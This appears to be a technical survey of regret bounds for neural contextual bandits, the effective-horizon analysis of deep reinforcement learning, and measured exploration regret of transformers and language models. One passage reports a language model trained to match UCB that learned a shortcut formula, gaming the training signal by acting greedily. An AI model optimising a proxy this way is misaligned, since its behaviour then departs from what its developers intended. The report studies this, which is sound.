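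The neural tangent kernel is, up to scaling, the product g(x) · g(x′). It measures how much a training step on x changes the prediction for x′. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced the kernel, proves that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that this connects network training to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from past examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes that the result depends on a nonstandard scaling of the weights.

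### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, use this theory to extend UCB to neural networks. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, gives each arm the score

f(x; θ) + γ · √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x)),

and pulls the arm with the highest one. The first term is the network's estimate of the reward and the second is an exploration bonus. The matrix Z starts as λ times the identity matrix. After each pull, the algorithm adds g(x)g(x)ᵀ to it, with the gradient rescaled for the network's width.

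The bonus is large when an arm's gradient points in a direction that earlier pulls haven't covered. Suppose the network has only two weights, λ = 1, and the agent has pulled arms with gradient (1, 0) 99 times. The bonus for another such arm has fallen from γ to 0.1γ. An arm with gradient (0, 1) still has a bonus of γ, and one with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has a bonus of about 0.8γ.

The algorithm then retrains the network on all past rewards by gradient descent, starting from θ₀ each time. The training loss includes a penalty, proportional to λ, that grows as the weights move away from θ₀.

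### Effective dimension and the size of the bound

The regret bound of Zhou and colleagues replaces the number of weights with the effective dimension d. Let H be the matrix of kernel values for every pair of the TK contexts, and let e₁, e₂, … be its eigenvalues, which measure how much the contexts vary in each direction. Then

d = Σ log(1 + eᵢ/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

With 10,000 rounds, four arms and λ = 1, d ≈ 4.2 if five eigenvalues are 8,000 and the rest are negligible. So d is roughly the number of directions with non-negligible eigenvalues.

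The regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the rewards suit the kernel. For T = 10,000, this is 500 when d = 5 and 10,000 when d = 100, which is vacuous. The full bound is much larger. If training runs long enough, it is approximately

3√T · √(dℓ + 2) · [ν√(dℓ + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2√λ · S] + 1,

where ℓ = log(1 + TK/λ), ν measures the noise and δ is the probability that the bound fails. S measures how poorly the rewards suit the kernel, and is small when contexts that the kernel treats as similar have similar rewards. The table assumes four arms, rewards of 0 or 1 (so ν = 1/2), δ = 0.01, λ = 1 and a favourable S of 1.

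| d | d√T after 10,000 rounds | Full bound after 10,000 rounds | Rounds until the full bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 42,000 | 280,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 180,000 | 8 million |

### The width the theorem needs

The theorem requires the width m, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, to exceed a polynomial in T, K, the depth and other quantities. One lemma in its proof requires m to be at least of order T⁷ when λ = 1. For 10,000 rounds this is 10²⁸ neurons per layer, roughly the number of atoms in a human body, and doubling the number of rounds multiplies the required width by at least 128. The lemma also includes a factor of the depth to the power of 21, which multiplies the width by about two million for a two-layer network.

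Zhou and colleagues say that this requirement is probably not tight. Their experiments used two-layer networks, with 20 neurons for 10,000 rounds of artificial data and 100 neurons for 15,000 rounds of classification tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. The digit network had about 784,000 weights, so Z would have had more than 600 billion entries, and they kept only its diagonal.

NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than linear methods. It also did better than a variant that keeps the features fixed at their initial values, although the two have comparable regret bounds and should behave almost identically in an extremely wide network. Its advantage over the variant therefore seems to come from changes in the features, which the theory treats as negligible.

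### When the bound grows linearly

Zhou and colleagues assume nothing about h except that it lies between 0 and 1, but S can make the bound very large. Suppose, for simplicity, that all contexts are unrelated under the kernel, that all eigenvalues equal 1, and that half the contexts have an expected reward of 1 and the other half 0. With 10,000 rounds, four arms and λ = 1, d is about 2,600 and S is 200, so the bound is about 24 million. Raising λ to 1,000 lowers d to about 11, but √λ · S grows and the bound rises to about 25 million.

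Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, prove that an adversary can choose contexts and rewards in advance so that this bound grows at least linearly with T. They prove the same about the bound for Neural Thompson sampling, a related algorithm. The algorithms' actual regret may be smaller than these bounds.

In the example, however, a vacuous bound may be appropriate. If a coin toss set each context's reward, no learner could predict the reward of a new, unrelated context. The best of four arms would have an average reward of 15/16 and any learner would average 1/2, so every algorithm's expected regret would be about 4,375 over 10,000 rounds.

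### A bound without the effective dimension

Deb and colleagues propose an algorithm, NeuSquareCB, with a regret bound of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The network predicts each arm's loss, and the agent usually picks the arm with the lowest prediction, b. It picks any other arm a with probability

1 / (K + γ · (predicted loss of a − predicted loss of b)).

With three arms, predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and γ = 100, these probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%.

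An earlier theorem converts a bound R on the regret of the network's predictions into a bound of order √(KTR) on the regret of the agent's choices. Standard results for wide networks give R of order √T, which makes the bound on the agent's regret of order √K · T^(3/4). Deb and colleagues lower R to order log T. Their proof requires the loss to have a single minimum and to rise at least quadratically away from it. Wide networks have many equally good settings of the weights, so Deb and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the predictions to single one out.

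The bound requires a very wide network with a smooth activation function (the function that each neuron applies to its input) and weights that stay within a certain distance of their initial values. The kernel matrix must also have only positive eigenvalues, which holds as long as no two contexts are parallel. The contexts don't have to come from a fixed distribution. A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, has a bound of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best policy, so the bound is much smaller when that policy makes few mistakes.

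The coin-toss example is hard to reconcile with these theorems. Their stated assumptions seem to hold, since the contexts are distinct and the proof itself relies on a wide network being able to fit any set of outcomes in hindsight. The proof then bounds the learner's total loss, measured as half the squared error, at order log T, which is about 9 for 10,000 rounds. But the expected loss when predicting a coin toss is at least 1/8 per round, or 1,250 in total. Similarly, the bandit bound of order √(KT) gives 200, while regret is at least 4,375. Either the constants hidden in the bounds grow with T in cases like this, or the theorems need an assumption that Deb and colleagues don't state.

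The experiments used six classification datasets and made the task harder every 500 rounds by showing more examples of the class on which the learner had been least accurate. NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on all six, while the older algorithms performed erratically. The networks had 100 hidden neurons and an activation function with a kink, and they ran without the random perturbation, so the experiments tested the algorithms outside the conditions of the proof.

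### Later algorithms with the same kernel

Much of the later work still relies on the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) describes several algorithms that use it to extend linear methods, including some for yes-or-no rewards and for comparisons between two arms. Another such algorithm, in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025), explores with an ensemble of networks. Its regret bound is larger than NeuralUCB's by a factor of √d.

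*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) reduces the computation needed for exploration by calculating the exploration bonus from only the network's last layer. Its regret bound contains a term proportional to T · m^(−1/6), where T is the number of rounds and m is the network's width. For 10,000 rounds, this term falls to √T only at a width of about 10¹², even if all its other factors equal 1.

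*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this theory to language model training. It uses a contextual bandit while training Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems, and gives a regret bound based on the effective dimension. The bound limits the regret of the bandit's choices, not that of the language model.

### Networks that learn features

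These theorems are closer to practice than the earlier ones in that the learner is a neural network trained by gradient descent. But the random initial weights determine which contexts count as similar, and training doesn't change this, whereas practical networks learn features, meaning they change their internal representation to suit the task.

Learned features can also leave out information, as apparently happened with the coin in CoinRun. A network with a fixed kernel would still distinguish two screens with the coin in different places, though its exploration bonus for the unfamiliar one might be too small to matter. So a guarantee for fixed features doesn't cover failures caused by information lost in feature learning.

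Recent work allows features to change, but under other restrictions. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (Terekhov, 2025) drops the requirement that the network be extremely wide and starts from a pre-trained network. The agent takes random actions to estimate the last layer, trains all layers together on more random actions, and then commits to the trained network. The regret over T rounds is of order T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,600 for 20 input numbers and 10,000 rounds, compared with 7,900 for an earlier algorithm for wide networks.

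The proof assumes that the pre-trained weights lie in a region around the right weights where the loss is convex, so that gradient descent can't get stuck. As Terekhov acknowledges, this assumption generally fails for networks with more weights than they need. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. The best weights then form a surface, and the loss around it is convex only if the surface is flat.

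*Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) studies a learner that needs no pre-training but resembles a single neuron. Each action is a point on an n-dimensional sphere, and the expected reward is f(θ* · a), where f is a known increasing function and θ* is an unknown direction. The learner chooses actions near its current estimate of θ*, with some random variation, and updates the estimate by gradient descent.

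For f(x) = x³, the regret is of order n³ + n√T, up to logarithmic factors. The n³ term comes from an initial search. With n = 20, a random guess typically has a correlation of about 0.22 with the true direction, so its expected reward is only about 0.01 and the agent learns little from it. The total is 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, which is no better than the trivial limit, and 28,000 after a million. UCB methods need a search of order n⁴, or 160,000 rounds. Gradient descent is therefore close to optimal for this problem, but the agent has only one feature to learn and knows in advance how the reward depends on it.

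Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a problem closer to the training of language models. Developers often train a network to predict how people will rate answers, then adjust the language model to favour answers with high predicted ratings. In the idealized version, the new policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the predicted reward and β a temperature, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Overestimating one answer's reward by 0.2 multiplies its odds against another answer by 1.2 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.1. A small prediction error can therefore cause a large loss after optimization.

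Higuchi and colleagues bound the resulting loss in true reward. Their network has two layers. Gradient descent trains one layer until many of its neurons align with the single hidden direction that the reward depends on, and a separate step then fits the other layer. The inputs follow a normal distribution. The bound compares two finished policies, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to earn reward while it learns.

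Bayraktar, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks*, use a different infinite-width limit, in which the neurons can move far enough to change the features. Their network keeps learning while it predicts a continuous stream of data. Its regret against the best fixed network stays below a constant if the loss satisfies a strong convexity-like condition. Without this condition, their bounds grow linearly with time, and they argue that we shouldn't expect sublinear regret when fresh random noise keeps driving the data.

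## Testing the bounds against deep reinforcement learning

The regret bounds for very wide networks don't cover networks of practical size. But researchers can train ordinary networks on many tasks and check whether any theoretical quantity predicts which tasks the networks learn. In 2023, a group at the University of California, Berkeley did this for 155 tasks, most of them short stretches of video games. The standard bounds predicted success poorly, and a new quantity, the effective horizon, predicted it much better.

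These tests measure sample complexity instead of regret. Sample complexity is the number of steps an algorithm needs before it has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy, so it doesn't count reward lost while learning. Every task restarts after a fixed number of steps, so no mistake is permanent.

### Why worst-case bounds are so large

If an episode has T steps and the agent has A actions, there are A^T possible action sequences. When only one of them earns a reward, an algorithm can do no better than try them one by one, as in the password game. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that the worst-case sample complexity in deterministic environments is about (T · A^T)/2. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, this bound is about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. The standard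 algorithms DQN and PPO, the latter used in the CoinRun experiment, each solve it in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Strategic exploration can avoid the exponential growth. R-MAX, a relative of UCB, assumes that every action it hasn't tried in a state gives the highest possible reward. In a deterministic environment with S states, each episode either follows an optimal policy or tries a new action in some state, so R-MAX needs at most S · A · T steps. For environments with randomness, *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) gives a best possible rate of order S · A · T³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the required accuracy. Both expressions grow with the number of states. Pong limited to 100 steps has about 35 million states and six actions, so S · A · T is about 21 billion.

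Practical algorithms rarely explore this way. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random. PPO samples actions from the network's output probabilities, which start close to uniform. In the worst case, such random exploration needs exponentially many steps.

### The BRIDGE dataset

Most of these bounds require a complete table of an environment's states, transitions and rewards, and for many popular games nobody even knew the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments with full tables. It contains 67 environments from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of games with randomly generated levels) and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid.

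Their program starts in the first state, tries every action, stores each new state it reaches and repeats the process from those states until it finds no new ones. It then merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same next states. To keep the tables manageable, the researchers limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and left out environments with more than 100 million states. In most Atari games the agent acts twice a second, so a ten-step episode lasts five seconds. The published *BRIDGE* files still take up 25.5 gigabytes.

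The researchers trained PPO and DQN on each environment for up to five million steps. They knew the highest possible score from the tables, so they could record when a run first reached it. For each algorithm, they tried two settings, took the median of five runs for each, and kept the better result. PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments and DQN solved 117.

### Acting greedily on random play

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting at random until the episode ends. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q acts optimally. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

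For example, suppose a robot makes 20 choices between left and right. Each move to the right earns a point, but the robot receives its points only at the end. If it moves at random after the first choice, it can expect 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 points for going right first and 9.5 for going left. Right also has the higher value at every later step, so acting greedily on the values of random play earns the maximum of 20 points, even though random play averages only 10.

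Laidlaw and colleagues turn this observation into an algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy). At the first step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random actions and averages the total rewards. It fixes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the procedure for the next step. This takes T² · Aᵏ · m steps in all. The effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m,

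for the k and m that make H smallest while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP's sample complexity is then T² · A^H, so H replaces T in the exponent.

In the example, k = 1 and about 18 random completions per action are enough, so H is about 5.2 and GORP needs about 14,400 steps. The worst-case bound is more than 10 million steps. If every sequence of moves led to a different state, the bound for R-MAX would be about 42 million.

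The effective horizon is long when random play rarely shows which action is better. Suppose only one of the roughly one million sequences of 20 moves earns a reward. The correct first move has a higher Q, but only by 1 in 524,288. GORP therefore needs hundreds of thousands of completions to detect the difference, and H is close to 20.

Acting greedily on the values of random play can also fail. Suppose an episode has three steps. Going left first gives an immediate reward of 0.75, and going right first leads to a reward of 1 only if the next two moves are also correct. Under random play, left is worth 0.75 and right is worth 0.25, so the greedy choice is left, which is wrong. GORP needs k = 3 here, meaning it has to try all sequences of three moves.

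For environments without negative rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it is enough to choose

m = 6 · ln(2TAᵏ) · max[Q · V / Δ²],

where V is the best attainable value, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions, and Q and Δ use the best k − 1 further moves before random play begins. The maximum is over the states that an optimal policy visits. In the example with 20 choices, this gives about 10,500 completions when 18 would do. The formula was often this loose in BRIDGE too, so the researchers used the tables to calculate tighter upper limits on H.

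### How well the bounds predict training

The researchers compared five bounds with the measured sample complexities. Three are described above, and the fourth uses the covering length L, the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. The fifth uses the planning window W, how far ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. In the example with 20 choices, W is 20 because the points arrive only at the end.

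The rank correlation in the table compares two orderings of the environments that an algorithm solved, one by the bound and one by the number of steps the algorithm took. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the measured number of steps. Accuracy is the share of all 155 environments that a cut-off on the bound correctly classifies as solved or unsolved by the algorithm.

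| Bound | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: typical error | PPO: accuracy | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: typical error | DQN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T · A^T/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 76% |
| Covering length, T · L | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% | 0.27 | 3.9 million | 85% |
| Planning window, T² · A^W | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% | 0.58 | 80,000 | 85% |
| Strategic exploration, S · A · T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 0.31 | 31 | 77% |
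| Effective horizon, T² · A^H | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 0.74 | 67 | 86% |

The effective horizon's ranking of the environments matches the algorithms' results about as closely as the results of PPO and DQN match each other, which is a correlation of 0.77. Its advantage in accuracy is large for PPO but only one percentage point for DQN. The worst-case bound adds almost nothing to the accuracy of always guessing that the algorithm succeeds, which would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The bound for strategic exploration is closest in absolute terms, but it depends on the number of states and is a poor guide to which environments are hard for algorithms that explore at random.

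A quantity that accounts for how training explores can therefore predict success where worst-case bounds can't. But for PPO and DQN this is a statistical result, not a theorem. The proved bound applies to GORP. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove bounds for two simple algorithms that resemble PPO and DQN more closely than GORP does, but neither uses a neural network.

The effective horizon should also shrink if designers add rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. The researchers tested this on 77 modified versions of the MiniGrid environments, with extra rewards for moving closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in sample complexity was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning window, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and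 12 for DQN. Assuming no change would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, so this test supports the effective horizon less strongly than the main comparison does.

### Environments with chance

GORP memorizes a sequence of actions, which fails when the same actions can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the 155 environments random by having each one repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of them, an agent could earn at least 95% of the best possible return by always choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random.

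Their new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the total reward of random play, so it can estimate values in states it has never visited. It then improves these estimates by looking up to k − 1 steps further ahead. The network only has to predict well on data like its training data, and the theory doesn't need it to be extremely wide. With total reward scaled to at most 1, the sample complexity is of order

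k · 5ᵏ · T³ · d · A^H / ε,

up to logarithmic factors. Here H = k + log_A(1/Δ²), ε is the permitted shortfall in reward and d measures the flexibility of the network. For ordinary networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a million weights and ten-step episodes, T³ · d alone is about a billion, while the experiments ran for five million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the success they observed.

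SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and none that both failed to solve. The rank correlation of its measured sample complexity was 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO's and DQN's was 0.48. These figures compare the algorithms with one another, not with a bound. The researchers searched for the best k and m in each environment but tuned PPO and DQN much less.

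### Later tests and language models

Both papers date from 2023, and later studies test the idea less directly. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) examines a flaw in policies made by conditioning a predictive model on reaching a goal. In 140 small random MDPs, the flaw tended to be worse where the estimated effective horizon was longer. The largest MDP had only 122 states, so this is far from a test on deep networks. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that the relative performance of algorithms after 100,000 steps of Atari training doesn't carry over reliably to 200 million frames. Results at five million steps might also depend on the amount of training.

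The effective horizon can also be defined for a starting policy that isn't random. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 environments and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how this affected sample complexity. This matters for language models because their reinforcement learning also starts from a pre-trained network.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting policy matters by training models to produce a particular film quotation. They varied the probability that a model would produce the quotation before reinforcement learning began, but didn't calculate an effective horizon. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, models with a raised probability learned quickly and models with a probability near zero never learned. Among the unmodified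 models, one that started at about 3.5% succeeded and a smaller one that started at about 0.5% failed, though these two also differed in other ways.

Models could learn the quotation even when their initial chance of producing it was negligible, provided the reward rose as their text came closer to it. This fits the effective horizon, because partial credit shows which changes help long before a model produces the full quotation.

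Long chains of reasoning make the problem worse. If each of 30 steps succeeds with probability 0.8, the whole chain succeeds about once in 800 attempts. For a simplified model of such tasks, *h1* (2025) proves that training on short chains first can reduce the sample complexity from exponential to polynomial in chain length.

### What the effective horizon leaves out

Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires the full table of an environment, so nobody can use it this way to forecast training on a large new task. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the pattern on the same dataset in which they found it, and some games appear there several times, such as Breakout with eight episode lengths. For full-length Atari games, they could only compare GORP's scores with those of the deep learning algorithms. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of the two algorithms in three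 more.

The effective horizon treats each step as a separate problem, so it doesn't account for what a network gains by reusing a skill. In Pong limited to 30 steps, GORP needed more than 80 million steps of experience, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to hit the ball once and applied the skill in every round.

The effective horizon doesn't predict what a trained network will do in a new environment. Procgen was designed to test agents on unfamiliar levels, but BRIDGE treats each level as a separate environment. Four of these levels come from CoinRun, and their effective horizons are at most 5. The effective horizon is the same whether an agent learns to track the coin or just to run right.

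## Measured regret of transformers and language models

The BRIDGE experiments counted the training steps a network needed to solve a task, not the reward it lost along the way. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can keep learning after training ends. Its weights stay fixed, but its next choice can depend on a record of its earlier actions and rewards, which it receives as input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they can measure a transformer's regret while it learns this way just as they would for UCB or Thompson sampling.

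### Learning to explore by imitation

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. During training, the network receives a record of past interactions with a task and has to predict the best action, which the designers know because they generated the task. The training doesn't reward exploration, but the trained network explores when it faces a new task.

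The network explores because the record often doesn't show which action is best. Suppose the training tasks use the two arms from the first section, which give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, in either order with equal probability. If a record shows ten pulls of the first arm and three rewards, the first arm is the better one in 27% of the tasks that produce this record. A network that minimizes the usual prediction loss therefore gives the first arm a probability of 0.27. Picking an arm at random with these probabilities is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues use this connection to prove regret guarantees, and show that the network can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training data.

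*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) describes a more general set-up. One algorithm plays the training tasks, and an expert labels the resulting histories with actions for the network to imitate. The network learns Thompson sampling, as before, if the expert knows the best action, and learns a confidence-bound method if the expert uses one. The paper covers LinUCB, a version of UCB for rewards that depend linearly on known features, and UCB-VI, a version for MDPs. Transformers are well suited to this because UCB needs only each arm's number of pulls and average reward, and attention, a transformer's basic operation, computes weighted averages over the history.

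### From training loss to regret

A low training loss guarantees low regret only under further assumptions. Suppose the network's choice differs from the expert's with probability at most ε per round on histories the expert would produce. By round t, the two have diverged with probability at most about εt, after which the network may lose up to 1 per round. The extra regret over T rounds can reach about εT²/2. With ε = 0.0001, this is 50 after 1,000 rounds and 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. For the network to preserve an expert's regret of order √T, ε must shrink at least as fast as T^(−3/2).

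The training data must also cover the histories that the expert would produce. If the algorithm that plays the training tasks chooses between two arms at random, it starts with twenty pulls of the first arm in about one run in a million. The network's average loss therefore hardly depends on what it does after such a history, even though a good learner often produces one when the first arm is better.

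The guarantee also requires that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks and that the network can represent the expert's method. Even then, it limits only average regret over that distribution, so regret in a rare environment can be much larger, as with any Bayesian regret bound.

### Learning from the luckiest runs

In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model without an expert. They let it play each task several times, train it on the runs with the lowest regret, and repeat. They first tried this on a single-layer transformer. In one set of tasks, the network saw the rewards of all actions after every round, including those it hadn't taken. Its weights converged to values that implement *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, a classical algorithm that favours actions with high total reward so far but avoids extreme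 choices. They prove this convergence for a simplified network with normally distributed rewards and infinitely many runs per task.

The theorem doesn't cover bandits, where an agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. With infinitely many runs, the selected run would be one that happened to pull the best arm from the first round. The network would then train only on histories in which the same arm is pulled every time. It would learn to pick an arm at random and keep pulling it, so its regret would be linear.

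With a limited number of runs the selection is less extreme, and the experiments show no such collapse. In a three-armed bandit lasting 100 rounds, the trained transformer abandoned the best arm less often than the untrained one. Park and colleagues also fitted a growth coefficient to the regret, where a value below 1 is meant to indicate sublinear growth. It was 0.65 for the trained transformer and 0.44 for UCB. But it was 0.59 for a greedy policy, which always pulls the arm with the highest average so far and has linear regret in the long run, so 100 rounds are too few to distinguish sublinear from linear growth.

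Another approach is to minimize regret directly during training. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this method to swap regret, which is how much an agent could have gained by replacing every instance of one action with another, such as every "rock" with "paper" in rock-paper-scissors. If all players in a repeated game have low swap regret, their joint play approaches an equilibrium in which no player gains from such a replacement.

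### Language models without extra training

A language model also reads the names of the actions, which a bandit algorithm does not use. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured how much these names matter. Three models were each given a choice of three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of each arm was enough to find the best.

In one scenario, the models recommended clothes to a user. Some arms had random strings as names, some had ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and some had names that let a model infer the arm's value from general knowledge. In the misleading versions, the best and worst arms swapped names. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, so an agent that always pulls the worst arm scores 1.

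| Agent | Random names | True ranks | False ranks | Helpful descriptions | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1, a standard form of UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the ranks were false, OLMo pulled the worst arm in almost every round. Gemini usually tried all the arms quickly, but misleading descriptions raised its regret to 0.56. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten runs, and none of the three is a flagship model.

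Trusting a name is sometimes reasonable. On these figures, OLMo would have lower average regret than UCB1 if more than 85% of the ranks it was given were true. Its average regret can therefore be low even though its worst-case regret is the highest possible, and a test that uses only truthful names would not reveal that worst case.

The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made the rewards negative by subtracting 100 from each, although the differences between the arms stayed the same. When names were misleading, warning the models of that possibility usually helped, but how much it helped varied widely.

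A larger model doesn't necessarily have lower regret. *TextBandit* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B quickly reduced its regret in bandit problems described only in words, while the larger Qwen3-8B had high regret throughout.

### Committing too early

The standard test comes from *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). The model is given a bandit problem in a prompt, for example as a choice between buttons, and must choose its next action. The models did not explore reliably without substantial help. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some prompts worked better with GPT-4, and that models did better with a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward than with a raw list of past rounds.

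In the typical failure, the best arm happens to give a poor first reward, the model switches to an arm that looks better, and it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure this with the suffix failure rate, the share of runs in which the model never picks the best arm again after a given round. A second measure shows how evenly the model tries the arms, which detects the opposite failure of never settling on one.

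Average regret can't distinguish these failures. Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 in expected reward. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that pulls the worse arm 10% of the time has a regret of 10. An agent that locks onto the worse arm in one run out of ten has the same average regret, but its regret is 100 in that run and close to zero in the others.

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' regret grew more slowly than time, both in settings where rewards need not follow a fixed distribution and in repeated games between models. Zhang, a co-author, summarizes the findings as low regret in some settings, but high regret even for GPT-4 on some simple problems. Unlike in bandits, the agent in these problems can learn what every action would have earned, so the high regret can't come only from a failure to explore.

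### Fine-tuning for lower regret

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, identify three weaknesses in language models: they settle too early on the best action seen so far, repeat actions that appear often in their history, and fail to act on their own correct reasoning. In bandits and tic-tac-toe, training the models by reinforcement learning on their written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

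Chen and colleagues examined the exploration strategies that such training produces. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds and tested them for 300 rounds. Some versions learned from the bandit's rewards. Others learned from a score based on the regret of each choice, which the researchers could calculate because they knew the arms' true average rewards. A third group earned a reward for choosing the same arm as UCB, and a fourth learned to write out UCB's calculations. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the suffix failure rate from round 150.

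| Agent | Average reward | Best arm pulled | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, no extra training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

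All the trained versions earned far more than the original model, and two slightly outperformed UCB. But they also abandoned the best arm in some runs, which the original model never did. How they compare with UCB on this measure is less certain, because each row covers only 64 runs. The trained model that abandoned the best arm most often did so in six runs, and UCB did so in three.

In this experiment, UCB's bonus for an arm with n pulls by round t was 0.5 · √(log t / n). In its written reasoning, the model rewarded for matching UCB usually replaced log t with log(n + 1). With that formula, an arm's bonus doesn't grow while the arm is neglected.

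Suppose an arm's first reward is −0.5 and the only other arm keeps averaging 0.5. UCB returns to the first arm after about 125 rounds, but under the learned formula the first arm's score stays at about −0.08, so the model never tries it again. In these bandits, an arm with a true average of 1 gives a first reward of −0.5 or less about 7% of the time.

The reward for matching UCB partly explains this shortcut. Late in a run, UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average, so a greedy model matches it in most rounds. The few rounds in which UCB explores contribute little to the training signal.

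A model trained to reproduce UCB's calculations, using only rewards of 0 and 1, made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards were negative and then often did not use its own results.

Park and colleagues also used their selection of low-regret runs to train language models. When Gemma-2-9b could see the rewards of all actions, training reduced its average regret over 50 rounds from 28.5 to 12.1 for one type of reward, but only from 20.6 to 20.5 for another. The evidence is weaker for bandits, where the change in regret was not statistically significant on a type of reward absent from training (p = 0.28 for both Gemma and Qwen3-8B). Gemma's highest regret in 50 runs fell from 195 to 172, while UCB's highest was 41.

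### Predicting an opponent's next move

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), not to minimize regret. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, ask when good prediction leads to good decisions. In each round, an agent acts while an opponent chooses a state, such as a move in rock-paper-scissors. The agent then sees the state and can work out what every action would have earned, so it doesn't need to explore as it would in a bandit problem. The paper measures regret against the best single action in hindsight.

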